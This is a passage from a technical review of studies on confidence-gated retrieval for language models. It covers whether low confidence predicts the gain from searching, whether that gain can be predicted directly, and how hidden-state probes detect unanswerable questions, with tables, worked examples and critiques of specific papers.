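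Low confidence only weakly predicted whether searching would help. Searching raised F1 on 35.4% of questions, and low confidence predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.628 (0.588 to 0.633 for individual models). The rank correlation between uncertainty and the gain from searching was 0.154. Confidence predicted the quality of the final answer better, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.31.

The gate averaged an F1 of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always searching and 0.401 for never searching. An oracle that picked the better of the two answers for every question reached 0.523. Sah and colleagues compared the gate with always searching for each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. After correcting for the number of tests, they found three significant differences, two favouring the gate and one favouring always searching.

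The results for the OpenAI model cast doubt on the average advantage of 0.016 over always searching. That model's cut-off was 1.0, so it searched unless it reported complete certainty. It searched for at least 95.8% of questions in every dataset, which is almost the same as always searching, yet it scored about 0.016 higher on average. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it searched for every question and still scored 0.015 higher. This model also had one of the two significant advantages, on Natural Questions. It skipped the search on 1.2% of questions there, which could raise the average F1 by at most 0.012, but the measured advantage was 0.034. The rest must have another cause, such as random variation between runs (this endpoint did not allow the setting that minimises it) or failed requests, which counted as zero.

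A separate analysis avoids most of this problem by combining saved answers from the runs with and without search. For the Google model, whose cut-off was also 1.0, the combined answers had an F1 of 0.500 with searches on 62.6% of questions, the same as the model's average F1 when it always searched. The two figures cover slightly different sets of questions because the analysis leaves out unusable replies. The result suggests that the gate avoided over a third of the searches without making the answers worse, which is useful if searches are expensive, but it did not improve the answers.

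Sah and colleagues also compared their gate with a policy that searched for the same number of randomly chosen questions. The gate scored 0.024 higher on average and did better in 17 of 18 combinations. Part of this margin may have the same unknown cause, because the random policy also reused saved answers. The AUROC does not depend on the gated runs, so it is more reliable evidence that low confidence has some relation to the gain.

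### When the gate beats a simpler policy

Dong and colleagues compared gates with harder baselines than a system that always searches, because a system can also save passages without a gate, by reading fewer for every question or by skipping some searches at random. They compared the best gate with the best policy that ignores the question, with the same cap on the average number of passages per question. The gates used the average log probability of the tokens in the remembered answer to set the number of passages at zero, one or five. Dong and colleagues chose all cut-offs on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another.

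The experiments had seven main settings of about 2,000 questions each, using two sizes of the model Qwen3 and the two text sources described earlier (small pools of passages and a Wikipedia index). The rescue and harm rates in the table are for five passages, and the gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the best simple policy.

| Setting | Rescues / harms (%) | AUROC, zero to one passage | AUROC, one to five passages | Gain, cap of 0.5 | Gain, cap of 2 | Gain, cap of 2, equal time |
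|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pools | 33.7 / 3.7 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 7.5 | 1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pools | 44.3 / 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 5.4 | 0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pools | 18.9 / 2.8 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 14.7 / 13.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 16.9 / 8.4 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 2.9 | 0.6 | −2.7 |
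| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 9.2 / 15.8 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 12.3 / 12.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

With a cap averaging half a passage per question, the gate outperformed the best simple policy in all seven settings. With the pools, for example, the best simple policy gives one passage to a random half of the questions, while the gate gives one to the half on which the model is least confident. Dong and colleagues call this rationing, and it works even when search almost never does harm.

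Once the system could retrieve a passage for every question, a gate could help mainly by preventing misleading passages from replacing right answers with wrong ones. In the pools, passages did little harm, so the gains nearly vanished. When the simple policy could also read two or three passages for every question, it overtook the gate, by 1.3 points on TriviaQA with a cap of two passages. On Wikipedia, harms were common, and the 8B model gained 5.1 points on TriviaQA by searching on only 39% of questions. The 32B model's 3.5-point gain on Natural Questions is less secure. It shrinks to 0.6 points when an answer has to match the reference exactly, because the usual scoring accepts any answer that contains the reference and this model writes longer answers after reading.

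Confidence was much less useful for deciding how much to read. Most of the AUROCs for the step from one passage to five are indistinguishable from chance. The model's confidence in its remembered answer is measured before it reads anything, so it has little bearing on whether one passage was enough. Adding a second cut-off, so that the gate could choose among zero, one and five passages, did not significantly improve results in any of the seven settings.

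The search tool's own scores, which measure how closely each passage resembles the question, sometimes did better. They predicted the benefit of reading more with AUROCs of 0.69 on the Natural Questions pool and 0.61 on the MS MARCO pool, but were little better than chance on the TriviaQA pools and on Wikipedia. Because these scores exist only after a search, they can help a system decide how much to read but not whether to search.

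Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, studied an even more lopsided case. Another model had generated the questions from the documents that the system later searched, so a successful search almost always supplied the answer. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, always using retrieved text achieved 92% to 99.8% of the accuracy possible with a perfect choice between memory and search. Confidence predicted correct remembered answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.81, but using it to decide when to search could add almost no accuracy. In a pilot with one of the models, using confidence to choose between remembering, searching and abstaining did worse than always searching. Lee and colleagues had fixed the criteria for success before running the pilot, which makes the negative result more credible.

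### Recalibration and fixed cut-offs

Better calibration did not improve Dong and colleagues' gates. For the 8B model on Natural Questions, recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.03. But it changed none of the gate's decisions in any of the 50 combinations of setting and score they checked, including this one, as expected when cut-offs are tuned on data.

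Recalibration changes decisions when the cut-off is a fixed number. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) recorded three models' answers and stated confidence before any search and after each of up to three searches. He then replayed these records through a policy that answers once confidence reaches 0.7 and otherwise searches again. If no searches are left, the policy abstains or passes the question on. Because the answers and evidence stayed the same, any difference in decisions came from the confidence scores given to the policy.

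The models were overconfident, so recalibration lowered their confidence scores and the policy searched more. For Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue, the average number of searches per question rose from 0.26 to 2.92. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 15.9% to 45.5%, but it answered only 7.3% of all questions, so the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 15.9% to 3.3%. Always searching three times and then answering got 54.9% right, with only slightly more searches.

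The evidence in this test mixed distractors with passages that the datasets mark as supporting the answer, so it was probably more helpful than ordinary search results. Across the three models, each additional search rescued an average of 17.7% of answers and harmed 3.6%. Chhikara points out that these averages do not show whether confidence can be used to identify the questions that benefit, and he recommends estimating the value of the next search separately.

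### The cost of measuring confidence

Writing a draft answer to every question also takes time. Let T₀ be the time for one draft, Tₖ the time to search and answer with k passages, and s the share of questions on which the gate skips the search. If the skipped questions are typical, the gate is faster than always searching when

T₀ + (1 − s)Tₖ < Tₖ, or s > T₀ / Tₖ

Dong and colleagues measured these times on a single graphics processor. Writing the answer took most of the time and reading the passages added little, so the draft took nearly as long as an answer with one passage. For the 8B model on the TriviaQA pools, T₀ was 107 milliseconds and T₁ was 146, so a gate had to skip more than 73% of searches to save any time. Across all settings, this break-even share ranged from 73% to 96% for one passage and from 39% to 67% for five.

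The last column of the table above compares policies that take the same time per question. The gate now loses in all three pool settings and for the 8B model on Natural Questions with Wikipedia. The rationing gains also disappear in these four settings. With a cap of half a passage, the 7.5-point advantage on the TriviaQA pools becomes a 6.1-point deficit. A system with time to write a draft would do better to use that time to read a passage. The gate keeps an advantage in the three settings where it skips the search on at least 60% of questions, so the draft is usually the final answer.

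These times would differ in a system that handles many requests at once or reuses work between the draft and the final answer. The gate of Wang and colleagues saves time by generating only 20 tokens. That helps less with short factual answers, which Dong and colleagues limited to 24 tokens.

Because the results depend so much on the model and search tool, a team might run a small trial before building a gate. Dong and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing 400 questions with known answers. From each draw they picked the fastest policy whose accuracy was within one point of the best fixed policy, then checked it on the remaining questions. On the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools, 98% of draws led to the correct choice, which was to read five passages every time. The trials were much less reliable for the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where a gate could help most. Only 17%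 of those draws led to the same policy as the full data, and 56% led to one that was more than one point worse than the best fixed policy. A more cautious selection rule reduced that 56% to 10%. A trial of 400 questions can therefore be enough to show that a gate is unnecessary, but it may be too small to tune one.

### A paradox in medical questions?

She, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* that confidence becomes unreliable on the questions where search is most valuable. They tested the model Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice medical tests. MedQA contains questions from the US licensing exam, the medical part of MMLU-Pro covers broader health and biology, and MedXpertQA has specialist questions with ten options each. They measured confidence mainly as the difference between the probabilities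 of the two most likely options.

| Test | AUROC of confidence | Answers helped by search | Answers hurt by search | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.781 | 23 | 17 | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 0.891 | 11 | 13 | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.506 | 66 | 13 | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 |

She and colleagues conclude that confidence is an unreliable way to decide whether to search on difficult medical questions, and that systems should search by default. Searching by default looks right for MedXpertQA, but the evidence that confidence is a poor guide to searching is weaker, for several reasons.

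The AUROC in the table measures how well confidence predicts whether a remembered answer is correct. She and colleagues do not report how well confidence predicts whether searching will help, so the table does not directly test the claim about routing.

Confidence also had little chance of predicting correctness on MedXpertQA, because the model's 14.8% accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing alone. Suppose the model knew a share k of the answers and guessed at random on the rest. Then k + 0.1(1 − k) = 0.148, so k is about 5%, and nearly two thirds of the right answers were lucky guesses. No score can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one in advance, so even a score that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would have an AUROC of only about 0.68. This is a simplification, since real models can often rule out some options.

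Low accuracy is not the whole explanation. She and colleagues also tested five much larger models, which got between 30.5% and 57.5% of MedXpertQA questions right, and the AUROCs of their stated confidence were still between 0.408 and 0.614. Two of these models had AUROCs near chance (0.461 and 0.542) on the easier MedQA too, so the contrast between easy and hard questions did not hold for all of them. With 200 questions per test, a model that gets 96% right has only eight wrong answers from which to calculate an AUROC. The paper gives no search gains for these five models, so their results cannot confirm that confidence fails where search helps most.

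The search collection held 10,000 documents from MedQA's training set, so it suited MedQA but not the other two tests. Search still brought the largest improvement on MedXpertQA. The documents may have contained useful facts, or the extra text may have helped in some other way. A comparison with irrelevant medical documents could have separated these explanations. The gains on all three tests might be quite different with another collection.

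Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The AUROC of the margin on MedXpertQA is 0.506 in the main results, 0.45 in a comparison of scores and 0.391 in a test on 200 questions. For MMLU-Pro it is 0.891 in one place and 0.83 in another. If every question has one answer with search and one without, the number of questions search helped minus the number it hurt should equal the change in the number of correct answers. On MedXpertQA that difference is 53, but a rise of 11.2 points on 500 questions is 56. On MedQA the difference is 6, but the change in accuracy corresponds to 12 questions.

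The reported failure of the gates has a similar problem. On the 200-question sample, gates based on five scores reached at most 19.0%, while always searching reached 27.0%. Yet She and colleagues say they tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 and kept the best. For the margin, a cut-off of 1 means always searching, so the best result should have been about 27%. On the full set of 500 questions, the best cut-off was 1, and the gate matched always searching at 26.0%.

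Even a perfect gate would not have done much better than always searching on MedXpertQA. Search hurt 13 of the 500 answers, so perfect choices could add at most 2.6 points. By the same calculation, a gate could add at most 3.4 points over the better fixed policy on MedQA and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro. The potential gain from a gate is similar across the three tests, although the average benefit of search differs greatly. The poor AUROC on MedXpertQA matters little as long as the system always searches.

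### Three AUROCs for three different tasks

The AUROCs from these studies look comparable but describe different tasks:

| Study | What the score has to separate | Questions included | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| She and colleagues | Right remembered answers from wrong ones | All | 0.506 to 0.891 |
| Dong and colleagues, first passage | Rescues from harms | Those whose correctness changes | 0.63 to 0.74 |
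| Sah and colleagues | Questions on which search raises F1 from all others | Nearly all | 0.628 |

One score can work well for some of these tasks and poorly for another. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, half with high confidence and half with low.

| Confidence | Right, stays right | Right, harmed | Wrong, rescued | Wrong, stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
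| Low | 9 | 1 | 8 | 32 |

At both confidence levels, searching makes 10% of right answers wrong and corrects 20% of wrong ones. Confidence therefore helps predict the effect of searching only by predicting whether the remembered answer is right.

The score's AUROC is 0.80 for separating right from wrong answers, and also 0.80 for separating rescues from harms. Of the 50 possible pairs of a rescue and a harm, the rescue has lower confidence in 32, and 16 are ties, which count half. The two figures agree because every rescue starts from a wrong answer and every harm from a right one. A score can therefore have a good AUROC on the second task, which Dong and colleagues used, without containing any information about the search tool. The AUROC falls to 0.67 for separating rescues from all other questions, as Sah and colleagues did, because the other questions include 32 low-confidence answers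 that search fails to fix, and these have the same confidence as the eight that search does fix.

Searching only at low confidence is still worthwhile in this example. It corrects eight wrong answers and makes one right answer wrong, a net gain of seven. Always searching corrects ten and makes five wrong, a net gain of five. But 42 of the 50 low-confidence searches don't correct an answer.

The experiments fit this pattern, although their models, search tools and scoring differ too much for a close comparison. When confidence is low, a search is more likely to correct a wrong answer and less likely to replace a right one with a wrong one, mainly because the remembered answer is more likely to be wrong already. Confidence is therefore useful for choosing which questions to search when only a few searches are allowed, or for protecting right answers when search results are often misleading.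 It is much less useful for identifying the wrong answers that a search would correct.

If searches took no time or money, a system would only need to identify exactly which remembered answers were wrong. Searching for all of those would give the highest accuracy possible from choosing between memory and search. The ideal gate in Marina and colleagues' data searches this way, and on Natural Questions about 71% of its searches still leave the answer wrong. When searches are slow or expensive, a system would also need to predict which ones will succeed.

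## Can the gain from searching be predicted directly?

A developer could train a model to predict the gain from searching instead of relying on confidence. The training data would be questions whose gain has already been measured, which requires repeated runs both with and without search.

### Why one pair of runs is not enough

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right whether or not it searches. The gain from searching is zero, but if the model is run once with search and once without, searching will appear to correct a wrong answer a quarter of the time and to spoil a right one another quarter. Repeating the runs with and without search separates the gain from this random variation.

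In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) collected 45,632 runs on 3,168 questions for this purpose. When asked for Leonard Nathan's birthplace, their model was right in one of four runs without search and in all four with it, so the measured gain is 0.75. A single pair of runs would have had a one in four chance of showing no gain.

Even with four runs of each kind, random variation makes the gains look more spread out than they are. Ning and colleagues correct for this by multiplying only results from different runs when they estimate the square of a gain. For the Nathan question, this gives 0.5 instead of 0.75² = 0.5625.

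*CoBRA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide when to search, using a method that takes less compute. It runs each question once with search and once without, turning off randomness, and relies on a large number of questions to average out the errors. This can work for training, but the label on any one question may still reflect luck.

### Success level and gain

The largest test in *SearchHorizonBench* used 1,632 questions that require combining several facts. A DeepSeek model either had to answer by reasoning from memory or could make up to three searches before answering. Before these runs, a forecaster estimated the chance of a correct answer under each action.

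Ning and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Let ℓ be the average of the two forecast probabilities, which they call the success level, and let f be the forecast gain. If ℓ\* and Δ are the true values, the expected Brier score, averaged over the two actions, is

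(ℓ − ℓ\*)² + ¼(f − Δ)² + V

where V is the variation that remains even with perfect forecasts.

For example, suppose the true chances are 0.5 without search and 0.7 with it, and the forecaster gives 0.8 for both. The true level is 0.6 and the true gain is 0.2, while the forecasts have a level of 0.8 and a gain of 0. The level error contributes 0.2² = 0.04, the gain error contributes 0.2²/4 = 0.01, and V is 0.23, so the score is 0.28. Changing both forecasts to 0.6 removes the level error and lowers the score to 0.24, but the forecasts still imply that searching makes no difference.

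Something similar happened in the experiment. The last column below shows the share of the variance in gains that each method explains. A negative figure means the method did worse than predicting the average gain for every question.

| Basis of the forecast | Brier score | Squared gain error | Variance in gains explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's raw probabilities | 0.2374 | 0.0772 | −68.6% |
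| Average success rates on 120 earlier questions | 0.2145 | 0.0460 | −0.5% |
| Calibrated probabilities | 0.1797 | 0.0459 | −0.2% |
| Raw probabilities and simple text features | 0.1796 | 0.0457 | 0.1% |
| Average success rates for each type of question | 0.1836 | 0.0454 | 0.7% |
| Dataset and number of reasoning steps | 0.1846 | 0.0451 | 1.5% |

Using the same average success rates for every question gave a Brier score of 0.2145, and calibration cut it to 0.1797. Better estimates of the level account for 99.9% of that improvement. Using separate averages for each of the five question types achieved 88.9% of the improvement, so most of it came from differences between the types. For example, the model correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that compare two things.

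Calibrating the raw probabilities reduced the error in predicted gain from 0.0772 to 0.0459. But predicting the historical average gain for every question did almost as well, with an error of 0.0460.

These methods predicted the gain poorly even though it varies widely from question to question. Searching raised the chance of a right answer by 5.7 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points after correcting for random variation between runs. None of the methods explained even 2% of the variance.

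More training data helped little. Ning and colleagues trained predictors directly on the gain, using up to 1,100 questions answered by the same model with the same search tool. The best predictor explained 0.7% of the variance in the gain, with a 95% interval from −1.8% to 3.1%. The predictors were fairly simple regressions on the forecasts, features of the text and a general-purpose numerical summary of its meaning. None used the model's internal activations, so a richer predictor might do better.

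### What knowing the gain would be worth

To put a value on this missing information, Ning and colleagues gave each right answer 1 point and subtracted 0.005 points per thousand tokens. On a separate set of forty questions, searching added about 7,000 tokens per question. With this penalty, a typical search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 3.5 percentage points.

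They then chose an action for each question using the graded results of two runs of each action, and scored the choice on two other runs. The result was 2.49 percentage points better than the better of always searching and never searching. With the measured gains and an assumed fixed cost for every search, the improvement was nearly the same, at 2.48 points. With the measured costs and an assumed fixed gain, it was 0.68 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

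The benefit came from avoiding searches that helped too little to justify the tokens they used. When token use wasn't penalized, the method scored 0.36 points below always searching, a difference within the margin of error. The 2.49 points also don't account for the computation needed for the four graded runs, which a working system could not do for every new question.

A rule that a real system could use did worse. It asks the model for two answers from memory, accepts the answer if they agree and searches if they don't. The answers agreed 65% of the time, and skipping those searches saved an average of 3,451 tokens per question. But the two trial answers used 2,210 tokens, and accuracy was 1.87 points lower than with always searching. After counting the net token savings, the rule still scored 1.25 points below always searching.

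### Needing help and benefiting from it

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes need from utility. Need means that the answer without a tool is unsatisfactory, and utility is the gain from using one.

In one test, models had to describe people, things and terms taken from real chat logs. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gave factually weak or middling answers to 350 of 500 requests. Web search improved only 44% of these and made 32% of the good answers worse. When asked about "Sky Blue", the model accurately described the colour from memory. After a search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it wrote about the club instead and made factual errors.

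Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the hidden states of six open-weight models to predict need and positive utility. Across the 18 combinations of model and web-search task, the average AUROC was 0.68 for need and 0.63 for utility. Need was easier to predict in 13 of the 18. Adding a description of the search tool did not help, and the average AUROC for utility fell slightly to 0.61.

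The utility classifiers may have been detecting mainly need, since an answer that is already good has little room to improve. In the GPT-OSS-120B test, a score that identified need perfectly but contained no information about the search would have had an AUROC of 0.72 for utility. The trained utility classifier reached 0.69.

### Predictors that use the search results

If predictors lack information about what the search will return, they should improve once they have the results. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared predictors with access to different information. They tested two models, with 8 and 10 billion parameters, on three datasets, using two ways of searching Wikipedia and three automatic measures of answer quality.

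The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured gain, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The dataset columns show results for the model Falcon3 with keyword search. Their quality measure is whether the reference answer implies the model's answer. The last column covers all 36 combinations of model, dataset, search method and quality measure.

| Information available to the predictor | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Range over all combinations |
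|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (how rare its words are) | 0.120 | 0.009 | 0.000 | −0.081 to 0.141 |
| Question and passages | 0.428 | 0.405 | 0.403 | 0.121 to 0.499 |
| Model's internal states, with and without passages | 0.484 | 0.476 | 0.517 | 0.350 to 0.606 |
| Question, passages and remembered answer | 0.485 | 0.546 | 0.609 | 0.362 to 0.687 |
| Question, passages and both answers | 0.503 | 0.599 | 0.653 | 0.451 to 0.889 |

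Dado and colleagues call the predictor in the third row Internal Prober. It processes the question with and without the passages, and estimates the quality of each answer before the model writes it. It also trains small sets of added weights that adjust the model's processing, whereas an ordinary hidden-state probe leaves the model unchanged. Internal Prober outperformed the predictor that used only the text of the question and passages, and needed far less computation than writing both answers.

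The jump between the top two rows has two possible causes. The question-only predictors don't use the search results, and they are also untrained formulas from research on search engines, while all the others in the table learned from 24,000 questions. Training evidently matters a great deal, because untrained predictors that did use the search results mostly had correlations below 0.3. Dado and colleagues did not train a predictor on the question alone. The regressions of Ning and colleagues come closest to that, and they also failed, though with far less training data.

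For the bottom row, Dado and colleagues measured the gain from one pair of answers per question, so a predictor that has both answers can partly detect which one happened to turn out better. That is useful for choosing between two finished answers, but easier than predicting the average gain over many runs.

The correlations are also not directly comparable with the results of Ning and colleagues, because Dado and colleagues define the gain as the logarithm of a ratio. An improvement in quality from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1. This gives great weight to questions that the model answers very poorly from memory, so a predictor can score well partly by identifying those questions.

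Better predictions led to modestly better answers. With Falcon3, keyword search and GPT-4o as the judge, always using the passages scored 0.477 on Natural Questions, Internal Prober scored up to 0.501, and a perfect choice would have scored 0.558. On HotpotQA, the score rose only from 0.525 to 0.530. The benefit shrank further when a more accurate search method supplied the passages. Falcon3's score on the table's quality measure did not change on Natural Questions and fell slightly on HotpotQA.

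The best evidence about whether to search thus becomes available after the search. That is too late to avoid the search, but the evidence can still help a system decide whether to use the passages or ignore them, which is worthwhile if searching takes little time and compute but misleading passages are common. Dong and colleagues combined all the signals available before a search and still could not reliably predict whether five passages would be better than one, with AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.60.

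### A reported correlation of 0.72

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, report a much stronger result for models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. Their system calculates an uncertainty score after each step of the reasoning and uses it to help decide whether to search at that point. The score is a weighted sum:

0.40 × stated uncertainty + 0.35 × entity entropy + 0.25 × disagreement

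Stated uncertainty comes from asking the model how confident it is in its current conclusion. Entity entropy reflects how ambiguously or sparsely the document collection covers the people, places and things named in the step. Disagreement measures how much three alternative continuations of the reasoning differ.

Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between this score and the benefit of retrieval. The score would explain about half of the variance, compared with less than 2% in Ning and colleagues' results, if the two were comparable. But Guo and colleagues chose the weights to maximise this correlation on validation data and do not report it for separate test questions. Tuning the weights probably explains only a small part of the difference, because equal weights already gave a correlation of 0.64.

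A bigger problem is that they do not define the benefit or explain how they measured it. It might be a change in the accuracy of the final answer, or something easier to predict, such as whether the search found a relevant passage. The score also applies to single reasoning steps. A step that relies on an obscure fact is easy to distinguish from one that draws a conclusion from facts already given, so predicting which steps need a search may be easier than predicting which questions do.

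The score also uses the search index, because the system calculates entity entropy by looking up each named entity in the document collection with a keyword search. This takes much less computation than a full search followed by reading the passages, but it gives the system some of the information that a question-only predictor lacks.

There is better evidence that the score helps time searches. On MuSiQue, replacing it with random choices lowered F1 from 71.2 to 62.7, although the system still averaged 1.8 searches per question. The random version may have searched at pointless moments, so this comparison does not measure how accurately the score predicts the gain.

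### Training on the right target

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in agents that carry out tasks. At each point, a controller can let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. A failure score alone is not enough to choose between these options, because the expert can rescue only some of the tasks that are equally likely to fail. Confidence could not separate the mayor and founder questions for the same reason.

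They measured the consequences of each action in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, by replaying each task to the same point and trying every action from there. Regret is the average payoff lost by not choosing the action that turned out best. A controller trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513. The same kind of predictor, using the same 26 features, had a regret of 0.094 when trained to predict the payoff from handing over, and 0.069 when trained to predict the payoffs from both continuing and handing over.

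Calibrating a confidence score lowered its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318. Among tasks with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing the task over was best for 46% and quitting for 48%.

The expert in these tests had access to ideal solutions, but the advantage also appeared when a real model, GPT-5.4, took over. One controller used the features directly and had learned from the results of handing over. On 300 new tasks, it handed over 35% of tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% succeeded.

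The results were much weaker on question answering. On HotpotQA, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer and try again, regret improved by 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.061.

Changing the training target worked in ALFWorld because the features contained useful information about whether the expert would succeed. A capable expert can finish most tasks that are still recoverable, and whether a task is recoverable depends largely on what has happened so far. Ning and colleagues' regressions also had the right target, the gain itself, but their inputs contained almost no information about what the search would find.

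Even so, a model can learn to search less often without losing accuracy overall. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate an always-searching version of itself on questions where searching had clearly been worthwhile, and a never-searching version on the rest. On the datasets used in training, this model made 47% fewer searches than the always-searching version. Its score, accuracy minus 0.1 per search, rose from 0.354 to 0.415. Some of this improvement may come from recognising types of question, since searching was usually worthwhile on TriviaQA but not on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

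### How a weak predictor can still rank questions

Confidence has some ability to pick out questions that benefit from searching, which is compatible with the finding that the tested predictors explain almost none of the variance in gains. In the previous section's invented example of 100 questions, low confidence separated rescues from harms with an AUROC of 0.80. But confidence explained only about 5% of the variance in the outcome of searching, because most answers at either confidence level stayed right or stayed wrong.

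Sah and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Their rank correlation of 0.154 corresponds to only 2.4% of the variance in ranks explained, despite an AUROC of 0.628. They ran each question once per condition, so random variation probably weakened the correlation. The correlation with the average gain over many runs could be somewhat stronger.

Figures from *SearchHorizonBench* allow a rough estimate of how much such a predictor would help. If it explained 2% of the variance in gains (a correlation of 0.14) and its predictions followed a bell curve, searching would raise accuracy by about 8.1 points on the half of questions with the highest predicted gains and by 3.3 points on the other half. A system that can search for only half of its questions would gain 1.2 points of overall accuracy by using the predictor instead of choosing at random. But if the system can search for every question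 and a search must add 3.5 points to be worthwhile, skipping the lower half would increase the net benefit by only 0.2 points per skipped question, or 0.1 points averaged over all questions.

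## Does low confidence reveal that a question has no answer?

A policy that abstains at low confidence catches unanswerable questions only if models are less confident when they answer those questions. If a system can only answer or abstain, confidence has to be lower for wrong answers and unanswerable questions than for right answers. If it can search too, confidence must also differ between wrong answers, which a search may correct, and unanswerable questions.

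### Early evidence from hidden states

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three open-weight models questions, each with a passage that might not contain the answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models usually answered even when it did not. F1 measured how well unanswerable questions were detected, combining precision (the share of flagged questions that were unanswerable) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions that were flagged). The models' replies scored between 6% and 46%, while linear probes that read the last layer as the model began its reply scored between 76% and 90% after training on only 800 examples.

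The models therefore answered even though their activations contained enough information to show that the passage was insufficient. They did make some use of that information. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from one model's activations, the F1 of its replies fell from 50% to 31%. A small change to the prompt, telling the models how to reply if the passage did not contain the answer, had a much larger effect. It raised F1 to between 54% and 92%, which matched the probes on two of the three datasets.

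These experiments measured evidence sufficiency, not answerability. Slobodkin and colleagues left questions without a passage to later research.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a simpler signal that would carry over between datasets. They averaged a model's activations over unanswerable examples and over answerable ones, and took the difference:

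v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one text position. A new question's score is the length of its activations along the direction v. The researchers computed a candidate direction for each layer and position, added each one to the model's activations, and kept the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

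This method's direction found 82% to 84% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset it came from, slightly fewer than a trained classifier. On other datasets, the classifier's figure dropped by an average of 30% and the direction's by 7%. On SelfAware, a dataset of questions that have no agreed answer, directions derived from passages had an F1 of 71% to 79% with a new cut-off set for that dataset, but 46% to 57% with the original one. For detecting false premises in real questions, F1 was 59% to 62% even with a new cut-off.

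The direction also controls whether the models abstain, but it does not affect only unanswerable questions. Adding a large multiple of it made the two models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones. This is unsurprising, since Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on abstention.

### Right, wrong and unanswerable questions on two scores

Wagner compared answer confidence with a hidden-state probe on the same questions, without giving the models any passages. Five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered about 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. The unanswerable ones are philosophical or subjective, depend on too many unknowns, or concern matters on which scientists disagree. Wagner computed confidence from the token probabilities of the models' short answers. The probe had learned to tell answerable questions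 from unanswerable ones using hidden states from before the model began to answer.

The table shows the averages for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. Wagner rescaled both scores so that a typical question scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

| Group | Answer confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
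| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Right answers score high on both confidence and answerability, wrong answers score low on confidence but high on answerability, and unanswerable questions score low on both. A cut-off on confidence can therefore separate right answers from the rest, but it leaves wrong answers and unanswerable questions together. A cut-off on answerability separates out the unanswerable questions but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

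A rough calculation shows what this means for 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. Gemma answers 28% of the 150 answerable questions correctly, which gives 42 right answers and 108 wrong ones. Suppose the scores for right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Unanswerable questions answered |
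|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 42 | 108 | 150 |
| Answer if confidence is above 0.77 | 21 | 16 | 29 |
| Answer if the answerability score is above 0 | 41 | 105 | 4 |

The cut-off on confidence removes more than 80% of wrong answers and more than 80% of answers to unanswerable questions, so it is useful when the system can only answer or abstain. But it also removes half of the right answers, and the model still gives more answers to unanswerable questions than right answers. If the system searched whenever confidence was low, it would search for 121 of the 150 unanswerable questions. The cut-off on answerability avoids nearly all of these searches but lets through almost every wrong answer. Wagner then builds a policy that uses both cut-offs.

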